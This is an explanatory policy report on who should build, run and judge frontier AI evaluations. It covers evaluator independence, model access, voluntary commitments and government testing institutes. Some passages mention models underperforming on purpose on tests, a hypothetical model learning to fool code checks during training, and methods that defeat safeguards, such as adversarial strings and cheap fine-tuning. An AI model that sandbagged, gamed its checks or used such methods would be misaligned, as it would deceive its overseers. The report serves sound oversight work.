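# Who should build and run frontier AI evaluations, and how independent evaluators must be

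## Who can test frontier AI, and what independence means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The company that trains it, its developer, normally tests it for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and for tendencies such as deceiving its users. Government institutes also test some of these models, as do third-party evaluators, which are organisations that are neither developers nor governments. A structured test of this kind is called an evaluation. An audit is a broader check of a company's claims, practices or compliance against a stated standard, and may include evaluations. People disagree about who should do this work mainly because those who know a model best work for the company that profits from a good result.

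METR, a third-party evaluator, runs one well-known evaluation. As Florian Brand explains in ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, METR recorded how long each problem in a set of coding problems takes a human. Models then attempt the problems, and METR calculates the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. A result of four hours means the model finishes roughly half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

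Even this simple test involves six jobs. Someone chooses the problems and the scoring. Someone runs the model on them, which means deciding what tools, instructions and computing budget it gets. Someone interprets the score, for example by judging whether four hours is dangerous. Someone pays, and someone decides whether the public sees the result. Someone acts on the result, for instance by delaying a release. An outside evaluator can take on most of these jobs, but only the developer can act on the result, unless the law gives that power to somebody else.

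The jobs are hard to separate cleanly. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who did not design a test may need to know a lot about its design to interpret the score. Designing a test can also require access to the model. Testers have to draw out a model's abilities with prompts, tools and extra computing time, a process called elicitation, and they often find what works by trial and error on that particular model.

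### Access and independence

An evaluator with black-box access sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs, much as a customer does. White-box access adds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and its activations, the values it computes as it runs. Grey-box access lies between the two. An evaluator may also need access to things outside the model, such as company documents, security systems, offices and staff.

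The access evaluators need depends on who might misuse the model. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further and remove its safeguards, so Thurnherr and colleagues want the people who design misuse tests to be able to do the same. They add that thieves could leak a closed model's weights, so it may sometimes be wise to test such a model as if it were open.

Independence has several parts too, and an evaluator can have one without the others. For example, an organisation that takes no money from a developer can still be limited to testing what the developer allows. Money is the obvious part, because an evaluator who needs the next contract has a reason to be gentle. Independence also depends on whether the developer or its investors own a stake in the evaluator, and on social ties such as shared funders, friends and former colleagues. Control of scope concerns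 who picks the questions, the model version and the time allowed. Freedom to publish depends on whether the developer holds a redaction right, which is a contractual right to remove information from the evaluator's report.

Critics doubt that today's evaluators meet all of these criteria. The LessWrong essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, written by someone at the campaign group ControlAI, asserts that evaluation organisations claim to be independent of AI companies but are not. It also says that evaluations make outsiders prove that AI is dangerous, when developers should have to prove that it is safe. This second complaint would apply even if every evaluator were fully independent.

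Access and independence can also conflict. The digital-rights group CDT (2025) ranks assessments that rely on direct, privileged access as the least independent. It still values them because such access allows a thorough self-assessment and leaves a record for later scrutiny.

### Who should design a test

Thurnherr and colleagues concentrate on the first job, design. Three of the fifteen authors work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Others come from the UK's government institute and from Apollo Research and SecureBio, which work on evaluations themselves and so have some stake in the answer. They compare four approaches:

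- A government institute designs the test alone. It is independent and can use classified information, but this is expensive and does nothing to build up a field of outside evaluators.
- The institute hires outside experts and designs the test with them. This brings in rare skills and keeps oversight easy, at the price of more coordination.
- An institute, a foundation or an AI company funds third parties to design tests on their own. Several groups can then try unusual methods and replicate each other's work, though the funder sees less of the quality and the public has less hold over it.
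- The developer designs the test. It has the expertise and can do it cheaply, and it has a conflict of interest.

The conflict of interest could lead to more than easy questions. Thurnherr and colleagues cite research in which prompting or training made models underperform on tests of particular abilities or target a set score.

The paper explains eight criteria for choosing among the approaches, though its abstract mentions nine. Four concern the risk: how rare the subject expertise is, whether the work needs secret information, how urgent the test is, and how well the designer's incentives match the goal of preventing harm. The other four concern the method: how much model access it requires, how much it costs, how much technical skill it takes, and how easily someone else can verify that the test works.

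The criteria sort actors in two steps. The first removes everyone who lacks the necessary skills, clearance, access or money. The second compares the rest on how quickly they could act and whether they are independent enough given the stakes. If the best-placed actor has an interest in the result, whether that conflict is tolerable depends on whether a public body would notice a test that did not work, and how soon.

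One example is a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced bioweapon, in which testers attack the model's safeguards with nearly white-box access. The designers need rare knowledge of pathogens and may need classified data. Private organisations can rarely do large-scale work with classified material, so the first step excludes most of them. The second step favours a publicly accountable designer because the weapon could harm the general public. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that government institutes and related public bodies should build this test in-house.

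Thurnherr and colleagues give a different answer when the concern is a model that helps people use unclassified knowledge. Testers can then run a human uplift study, which measures how much the model helps people with a relevant task. Such a study requires biologists, but little model access and probably no secret information. For this kind of risk, they would have public bodies fund several third parties, and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can verify. They warn against overestimating how much work on biological risk requires a security clearance.

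The best choice of evaluator changes when a test requires deep knowledge of the developer's training. In a hypothetical case that is not from the memo, a developer rewarded a model during training whenever its code passed automatic checks, and someone wants to know whether the model learned to fool them. The test designer must know what the checks were, where they were weak, and how the model's behaviour changed between saved versions. This information is commercially secret, so a government clearance doesn't help. The developer has the advantage in skill, access, speed and cost, but its incentives are poor because a bad result could delay a product.

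The remaining issue is whether outsiders can check the developer's test. If the developer registers the test in advance, documents it and lets outsiders rerun it on the same saved versions of the model, the outsiders would probably spot a weak test. If the developer refuses, the case for having outsiders do the testing on the company's own servers becomes much stronger.

Both cases are illustrations and don't settle anything about real tests. The framework doesn't weight its criteria, and Thurnherr and colleagues say it is not detailed enough to serve as an algorithm. Two people who disagree about the size of a risk could apply it honestly and choose different designers for the same test.

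They also want more designers to choose from. If a few government institutes do everything, one budget cut could shut down the whole system. So they discuss twelve measures to create a market for third-party evaluations. Governments could publish free tools like the UK institute's Inspect software, give researchers grants and computing power, set standards for documenting tests, and accredit evaluators. They could also clarify who is liable when something goes wrong, and even assume that liability temporarily. Companies would report on their internal tests, publishing a redacted version and giving the government a fuller one. Institutes could also negotiate access on a third party's behalf, an early and modest version of later proposals on who pays and assigns evaluators.

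In January 2025, Thurnherr and colleagues regarded the subsidies as help for the next two to four years, after which governments would mostly provide oversight. Accreditation and free tools raise the quality of what evaluators sell, but evaluators still have an incentive to please developers if developers remain their main customers. Only public funding, brokering or a legal duty to buy the tests changes that.

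### Who should run and judge it

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied who develops audits, who collects the evidence and who judges it in other industries. They covered nine regimes, mostly in the United States: airworthiness of civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company annual reports, risk ratings of financial products, large online platforms, and cybersecurity for nuclear plants, for power grids and for government contractors. They also sorted auditors into four idealised types.

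| Type of auditor | Pressure on its independence | Resources | Competence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Answers to public scrutiny | Inflexible | Can build it if the public cares about the risk | Clearances and legal mandates |
| Private auditor that a public body appoints | Must do good work to be chosen again | Slow tendering | Specialists | Depends on clearance |
| Private auditor that the company selects | Gains from leniency | Flexible | Specialists | Depends on clearance |
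| The company's own staff | Serve private interests | At hand | Know the product | Internal |

The two middle rows describe what could be the same firm with the same specialists. The difference lies in who picks it.

Stein and colleagues use the nine cases to derive a three-step method for choosing auditors. The first step is to judge how critical the audit is, based on the possible harm to outsiders, the uncertainty about the risk, the cost of verifying the company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information involved. A public body, or an auditor it appoints, should conduct critical audits. The second step is to judge efficiency, based on how many audits are needed and who has, or could build, the staff, skills and access to do them. The third step is to choose auditors based on the first two. At one extreme, public bodies in aviation take a large part in developing audits, collecting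 evidence and judging it. At the other, radio devices are numerous, varied and less dangerous, so private auditors collect and judge the evidence and public bodies judge the auditors.

By this logic, public bodies should take part directly in grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks, such as those to national security. A private market under public oversight could handle checks of company governance, most security audits and standard black-box benchmarks. Stein and colleagues would let developers choose their auditors only where people understand the risk well and the procedure is standard, which is true of few tests for dangerous abilities.

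Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction like the US would need hundreds of full-time staff for the public share of auditing, with up to a dozen gathering evidence on a single threat. Many would have to be technical specialists, who make up over 70% of the auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The estimate is based on the US generative AI industry's 2024 value of $25 billion, and the industry has grown a great deal since.

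Stein and colleagues call these numbers rough, and they did not measure whether any of the nine regimes works. They found that public bodies do more where criticality is high. That is a precedent for AI, but it does not prove that greater public involvement prevents accidents. Their conclusion also depends on how dangerous frontier AI is, which they treat as an open question. Someone who thinks the risks are ordinary could follow the same three steps and arrive at something close to the regime for radio devices.

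### What safety engineers expect of an assessor

In 2023 the US government asked for comments on AI accountability, using a definition of "audit" that left out independence. Heidy Khlaaf objected to the omission in *Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, citing IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical equipment, which defines a safety audit as a "systematic and independent examination". Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. She did safety work for OpenAI until 2021 and has led safety audits of software for critical systems.

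In the practice Khlaaf describes, legislatures and regulators help set how much risk society will accept. The developer then makes a specific claim, such as that a device is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions, and assembles the evidence in a document called a safety case. Assessment of the software usually has two stages, a review of the quality of the development process and a separate, thorough examination of the product by someone independent. A regulator grants a licence only if the whole argument convinces it. Khlaaf considered this process too rigorous for uses that are not critical, and she opposed a general licensing scheme for AI.

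In her view, AI testing falls short of this because it mostly measures general abilities, without a stated use or an agreed limit on risk. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, compare it with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than "vehicles" in general. Safety engineers can also set numerical targets. Their four standard levels range from the strictest, where a safety function may fail on at most 0.01% of the occasions that call for it, to the loosest, where it may fail on up to 10%. Khlaaf and Myers West find no such figures in the safety frameworks of AI developers, who instead promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term. They think AI red-teaming, in which people probe a model for harmful outputs, has the same fault because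 it ignores the setting in which harm would occur.

Having a government run the tests does not answer this objection. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute describes its work as measuring capabilities that may pose risks, and Khlaaf and Myers West name the institute among the bodies taking the approach they reject. In their view, an evaluator could be fully independent of the developer and still be unable to say that a system is safe.

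Critics often call the result safety-washing, a term that AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) used from a similar engineering standpoint. Khlaaf and Myers West use the term "safety revisionism" for developers' practice of keeping established words such as "safety case" but changing what they mean, which gives a system "a veneer of safety" that can mislead the officials who approve it. Khlaaf made similar arguments to the press in 2026. When Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April, she objected, according to AI Now Institute summaries, that the company gave no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing security tools, and that restricting the release kept independent experts from checking its claims. In September she said that trusting companies to report the risks of their own products was a conflict of interest. According to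 an AI Now Institute summary, her op-ed that month called for independent oversight with meaningful penalties, as in aviation and banking.

The critique is strongest where a model goes into a defined system, such as a targeting tool, and the 2025 paper is mainly about military uses. It applies less well to misuse, because a stranger who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen is not using it in a setting that a developer specified, and there is no operator to write a safety case for that use. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that the misuse of new technology is an old problem, separate from system safety. That may be right as a matter of definition, but someone still has to find out whether the model can help with a pathogen. Khlaaf accepted in 2023 that testing large language models' capabilities for a given application before assessing the risks made sense, because nobody yet fully understood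 what the models could do.

### Where the expertise sits

The usual objection to demands for independence is the practical one that outsiders may lack the necessary expertise and information. Thurnherr and colleagues note that much of the expertise and data needed to develop evaluations is in the private sector, and a commentary in Fortune (2026) that favours independent oversight concedes that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies building the models. An assessor who does not know how a model was trained may test the wrong thing, or miss an ability that a better-informed tester would have drawn out. The training case above is the best support for this objection.

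This reply is stronger for some jobs than for others, though. Designing and running a test take the most inside knowledge. Judging the result, publishing it and acting on it take less, and a conflict of interest can do the most damage at those stages. For the bioweapons test, the reply is weaker even at the design stage, because government specialists hold most of the scarce knowledge. Khlaaf's kind of assessment draws on skills from aviation and nuclear power, where AI companies have no special expertise.

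Public bodies can also gain expertise over time. Stein and colleagues found that in aviation, health care and nuclear cybersecurity, they did so through continued access to company information. This helped them write more standardised guidelines, and private auditors later took over some of the work. Companies left to themselves may withhold what they know. Stein and colleagues cite oil companies' research on climate change and the information that financial auditors withheld in the Enron scandal, so they want governments to require companies to give public bodies access.

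## Voluntary access and the case for outside scrutiny, 2022 to 2024

In 2023 neither the United States nor Britain had a law that required developers to give outside testers access to their frontier models. Access depended on what the companies had promised and on who was asking.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists "internal and external red-teaming" first. The companies promised to draw on "independent domain experts" for all major public releases of new models within scope, and to pay particular attention to weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication and societal risks such as bias. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, and to publish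 their safety evaluations without dangerous details.

Promises about particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. Read literally, this meant a company could release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without outside testing. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to the signatory's own best model. The testing promise concerned public releases, so it did not cover internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company.

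Within that scope, the company still chose the experts and decided how much access and time they got. The experts had no right to publish, and the company didn't have to delay a release if they found something bad. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* noted at the time that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

Sixteen companies signed a second set of promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024, this time including Zhipu from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. These were more demanding in that each company would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. But the companies kept control over outside evaluation. According to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in the AGORA database of AI policy documents,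 risk assessments should consider external evaluations "as appropriate". Companies would also explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and others took part in assessing risk, so a company could comply by disclosing that it had involved none of them. British parliamentarians later accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. The scores measure disclosure, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it got no credit, even though most of the commitments didn't require publication. Still, more than a year after the first signatures, outsiders often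 couldn't tell whether a company had done what it promised. Wang and colleagues blame vague wording and the lack of any monitoring mechanism.

There is still a reasonable case for starting with promises, because they let companies try different methods, aim at something other than minimising legal risk, and follow one approach across several countries. The field was young, and a law that set the testing method in 2023 might have required a bad one. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, also values outside assessments, which it expects to add expertise and methodological independence. But it wants them "where appropriate", as a complement to the company's internal process. That leaves companies much the same discretion as the Seoul commitments, and it does not address critics' worry that a company will find an outside test inappropriate because it fears the result.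 California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have made outside audits compulsory.

### Governments as testers

In 2023 the UK set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, which the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes as the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI. The AI Safety Institute followed that November at the Bletchley Park summit, where, according to the institute, 11 countries and the leading developers agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations.

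Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four major developers that had agreed to pre-release testing had not yet provided access for it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The institute later ran pre-deployment tests, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit these with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. They also point out that the institute still cannot legally compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill.

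The institute has always been modest about what its tests establish. The AI Safety Institute (2024) called itself an independent evaluator and a "secondary check", said it was not a regulator, and took no responsibility for release decisions. Its goal was "not to designate any system as 'safe'". Later that year it explained more directly that the science was too young for an evaluation to work as a certificate.

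This caution has a technical basis as well as a legal one. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a failure to find one may only mean that the testers didn't try the right prompt or tool. The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, admitted that it was a long way from reliably getting as much out of a model as a determined user could. Limited time makes this harder. The institute's quick automated tests took one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, while a full examination with expert red-teaming could take several weeks, and a company close to a launch may not want to wait. The institute's answer was to write and review its tests beforehand, and possibly to do most of the work on an earlier model that resembled the final one. It was not known whether results from the earlier model would hold for the final one.

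So the institute agreed with Khlaaf that capability tests can't show a system to be safe, but it thought they were still worth running. It is useful for a government to learn early that a model can help with a cyberattack, even if nobody can certify the model as safe.

The US institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order and sat within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency. In August 2024 it signed its first access agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as frameworks for getting access to major new models before and after release. The institute would work with its UK counterpart to suggest safety improvements, but it could not veto a release.

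Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February and continues to test models and research ways to reduce their risks. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directed it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity and chemical weapons, assess foreign models, and resist foreign regulation of American technology. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, often on models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

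The US center has looked fragile since then. It recently changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, found in November that the center had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the center's officials to report to it informally. Some critics fear that the center will soften its findings to suit the industry, while others think its closeness to the president could bring it money and influence. A tester can be independent of the developer and still depend on a government that wants the developer to succeed. The administration finalised its voluntary framework for testing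 frontier models in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

China gives its testers the power that the British and American institutes lack. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the process with its local offices. A technical standard from early 2024 sets out what the company, or an assessor it hires, must check first. The test bank must contain at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse. Officials then test the model themselves. The Financial Times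 reported in July 2024 that they put batches of questions to models, many about politically sensitive topics and Xi Jinping. It also reported that one company failed without getting a clear explanation and spent months adjusting its model.

A company that doesn't pass can't lawfully launch, which gives the Chinese authorities much more power than the UK institute has. But the tests mainly check for content that the state forbids, along with discrimination, rights violations and similar harms. A model could pass and still be good at hacking. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public, so internal deployment isn't covered here either. The regime shows that a state can make testing a condition of release for a large industry, but there is little evidence here on whether the same system would catch the dangers that the Western institutes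 test for.

### Outsiders whom the company does not choose

The institutes and the experts in the White House commitments all get access with the company's consent. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) had already argued in *Outsider Oversight* that access by consent isn't enough. They reserve the term "third party" for auditors who have no contract with the company they examine. This definition is stricter than the usual one in AI testing and would exclude an evaluator that a developer hires.

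Their case starts from what such outsiders have achieved. The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It did far worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. They needed no permission beyond ordinary access to the products. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that the three companies named in the first audit had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which weren't in the first audit, still misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women, respectively. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and Amazon and Kairos may have been worse to begin with, but it is still decent evidence that public embarrassment gets companies to improve their products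 even if they never agreed to an audit.

Raji, Xu and colleagues compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental regulation. They found that the systems differ greatly, so a call for "audits" is vague unless it specifies who qualifies as an auditor and what auditors may see. They proposed a national incident reporting system, which would direct auditors to actual harms, and an oversight board to accredit auditors and monitor their conduct. Accreditation would also justify giving auditors legal protection and access that companies now refuse to outsiders.

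Language models made the lack of protection more pressing. To find out whether a model will help with a crime, a tester has to ask it to, which usually breaks the terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers, and in March 2024 they published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* and an open letter that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief by members of the same team, describes terms that expose safety researchers to bans or even legal action, and companies that suspend researchers who report flaws. The terms for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not let researchers break the models' safeguards, even to assess threats to US national security.

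They asked for two protections. A legal safe harbor would be a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows rules for disclosing flaws responsibly, like the promises companies already make to people who look for security holes in ordinary software. A technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. This is harder to offer because a researcher attacking a model looks just like a criminal doing so, and criminals would want to claim the exemption too. The proposal was to let trusted bodies such as universities vouch for researchers in advance, or at least to give suspended researchers a fair appeal. Anyone who used the protection to cause harm would lose it.

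The companies did little in response. In February 2025 Stanford HAI found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Some paid for reports of security flaws, as they had promised the White House, but few encouraged research into harmful behaviour. Developers have a reason for caution, since anyone who reads a published method for defeating safeguards can use it. But that risk is an argument for rules on disclosure, which the safe harbor proposal includes.

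### How much an evaluator needs to see

Even with both protections, an outsider would have only black-box access, which is enough for some questions but not others. It was enough for Buolamwini and Gebru because the harm they were investigating showed up in the outputs on ordinary photographs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that it is not enough for a general judgement about a frontier model.

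They argue first that a language model accepts more possible inputs than anyone could try, so a black-box auditor sees a small sample and has to guess about the rest. The guess is poor because the sample doesn't show why the model behaved as it did. The auditor also can't test the product's parts separately, so if a chatbot won't explain how to make a nerve agent, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. The difference matters a lot if a user can get around the filter. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, since its explanation may not match the process that produced the answer. And an auditor who finds a failure through black-box testing often can't tell the developer what to fix.

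White-box access improves on this in several ways. It allows better attacks, because an auditor with the weights can calculate how a small change to the input would shift the output, and use these calculations instead of guesswork to find inputs that produce a harmful answer. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used this method on open models to find strings of odd-looking text that defeated the models' safeguards. The same strings often worked on GPT-3.5, though rarely on Claude 2. Auditors can also alter the model's internal activations directly, or study them for signs of knowledge that its outputs don't reveal.

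Fine-tuning, which means training a model a little further, can reveal abilities that safety training has only hidden. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and never saw the weights, which suggests that evaluators can get some of the benefit of white-box access without it.

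Casper, Ezell and colleagues add another kind, "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, code, documentation and results of internal tests. With these, an auditor can also judge whether the developer's process was careful. They conclude that the deeper kinds of access allow much more scrutiny than black-box access, and that auditors should always state what access they had, because otherwise readers can't tell how much to trust a clean result.

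The second conclusion seems right, but it doesn't follow that every audit needs the weights. If a model is available only through a website and its weights are secure, ordinary criminals can't carry out an attack that requires the weights. Testing such an attack still gives an upper limit on the danger, which is useful if thieves might steal the model or if attacks transfer from one model to another. The UK institute asks for something in between: a version of the model without safety training, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, a fine-tuning service, and regular conversations with the developer's technical staff. This would cover much of what Casper, Ezell and colleagues want, but not inspection of the model's internals.

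Developers object mainly on security grounds. The weights of a frontier model are extremely valuable, each additional person with access makes a leak more likely, and training methods are trade secrets. The White House commitments support this objection, since the companies promised to limit access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs require it. But their public record on this promise is weak. Wang and colleagues gave the 16 signatories an average of 17% for weight security, and 11 of them scored zero. Some of these low scores probably reflect justified secrecy about defences. Still, a company that tells the public nothing about its security is less credible when it cites security as a reason to keep auditors out.

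An auditor can also use the weights without receiving a copy. Casper, Ezell and colleagues suggest that a developer keep the model on its own servers and let the auditor run white-box methods through a restricted interface. Auditors could do more sensitive work on site, on machines that the developer controls, with contracts and penalties as in other audited industries. (The employee-like access that some evaluators obtained in 2026 goes further in the same direction.) Each of these arrangements reduces the risk of theft but gives the developer more control over the work, which makes the auditor somewhat less independent.

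Evaluators also have secrets to protect. Questions that a developer logs may end up in training data, and the next model's score will then reflect memory as much as ability. A government's questions might also reveal what it knows about weapons. The AI Security Institute therefore wants guarantees that companies won't log its tests. But developers use logs to catch misuse, and without them a model with its safeguards off would run unmonitored. Secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a computer chip, may eventually solve this problem. The developer would load the model, the evaluator would load the test, and each would see only the agreed result. This is much harder to engineer for a frontier model spread across many chips than for a small model.

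### Open weights

All of these arrangements need the developer's cooperation, so some people see published weights as the only source of full independence. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023), whose signatories included many researchers, made the milder argument that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. With the weights on their own machines, evaluators can attack the model, retrain it and examine its internals for as long as they like. The developer cannot suspend their access or read logs of their work. Other groups can repeat the work on the same model, which is seldom possible with a commercial service that the company keeps updating.

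This is largely correct as a claim about independence, but open weights limit what an evaluator can study. They don't show how the developer trained the model, and most companies that publish weights don't publish their training data or process. They also don't include the filters and account monitoring that a commercial service uses, so nobody can use them to judge whether those safeguards work. The most capable models are also closed. On hacking tasks, the AI Security Institute found that the leading open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap has narrowed, but an evaluator who studies only open models will tend to learn about a danger after a closed model already poses it.

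The more serious limit is that a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can add a filter or shut the service down, but copies of an open model stay in circulation whatever evaluators find. The most important test for an open model is therefore the one before release, which evaluators still need the developer's permission to run.

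## Disputed tests and the first legal duties, January 2025 to August 2026

Problems arose with the voluntary arrangements three times in 2025. The first was a dispute over a mathematics test. The test has little to do with dangerous abilities, but the dispute raised the question of how much of a test a developer may pay for and see before the test stops being independent.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research group, announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of very hard mathematics problems for AI models. The next month OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had achieved a record score on it. In January 2025 the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not heard who was paying, and that most people had assumed only Epoch AI would hold the questions and answers.

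Epoch AI then described the deal in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see them and their solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked for permission before the November announcement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch AI didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions. The contract had never prevented Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, and it accepted that it should have been more systematic about telling them.

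Epoch AI responded that problems of this quality are expensive and that it had approached several funders. The Decoder, a news site, reported that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, told critics OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. The critics did not show that OpenAI broke this promise. But outsiders can't check a verbal promise, and a company can benefit from a test without training on it, for instance by picking the version of a model that scores best. The 50 withheld solutions are a better safeguard, though Epoch AI was still finalising that set in January, after OpenAI had announced its score.

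Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish such agreements without being asked. It also kept working for OpenAI, which had commissioned harder problems. Disclosure lets readers discount a score, but it doesn't remove the advantage a company gets from owning the test.

### Time to test

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3. People involved said the testing had become less thorough. A former employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in development. OpenAI replied that it had automated much of the work, that the checkpoints were nearly identical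 to the final models, and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The evaluators' own figures are less dramatic. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing periods that companies and evaluators have published, some of which are below. Claude Opus 4.6 did much of the research for it.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Time |
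|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute | Less than a week each |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
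| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR's time with OpenAI's models grew between o1-preview and GPT-5. The "days" the newspaper reported may well describe the time other testers got, and it isn't clear that the six months for GPT-4 measured the same thing. Still, METR said its work on o3 took "only three weeks", and it tested earlier checkpoints.

OpenAI did not say how long Apollo tested o3 for deception. The best evidence that short testing windows can limit evaluations comes from Apollo's later work with Anthropic. Apollo received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the model's release. It expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment.

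Outside evaluators' access improved more clearly than the time they had for testing. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside evaluators a version of o3 without filters or training to refuse harmful requests, but it did not report giving anyone direct access to weights or activations. METR also saw some of the company's internal test results for o3, according to OpenAI's system card. For GPT-5, METR could examine the model's written reasoning and got answers to an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

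OpenAI kept control of publication, however. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it released parts of its contracts, which require outside assessors to get its written approval before they publish. The contracts treat anything an unreleased model produces as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews reports to protect secrets and check facts, and it pointed to detailed reports that METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular had published after such reviews. But the clause does not limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing approval. OpenAI also offers to pay every assessor, whatever the result. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but does take free model access and usage credits, according to *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

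### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing any safety results. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, gives a timeline. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no model card, the usual safety document, because the release was "experimental". Google published a card on 16 April that did not mention outside testing, and on 28 April it added a reference to external testers without naming them. Google also declined to tell Fortune whether the AI Security Institute had taken part.

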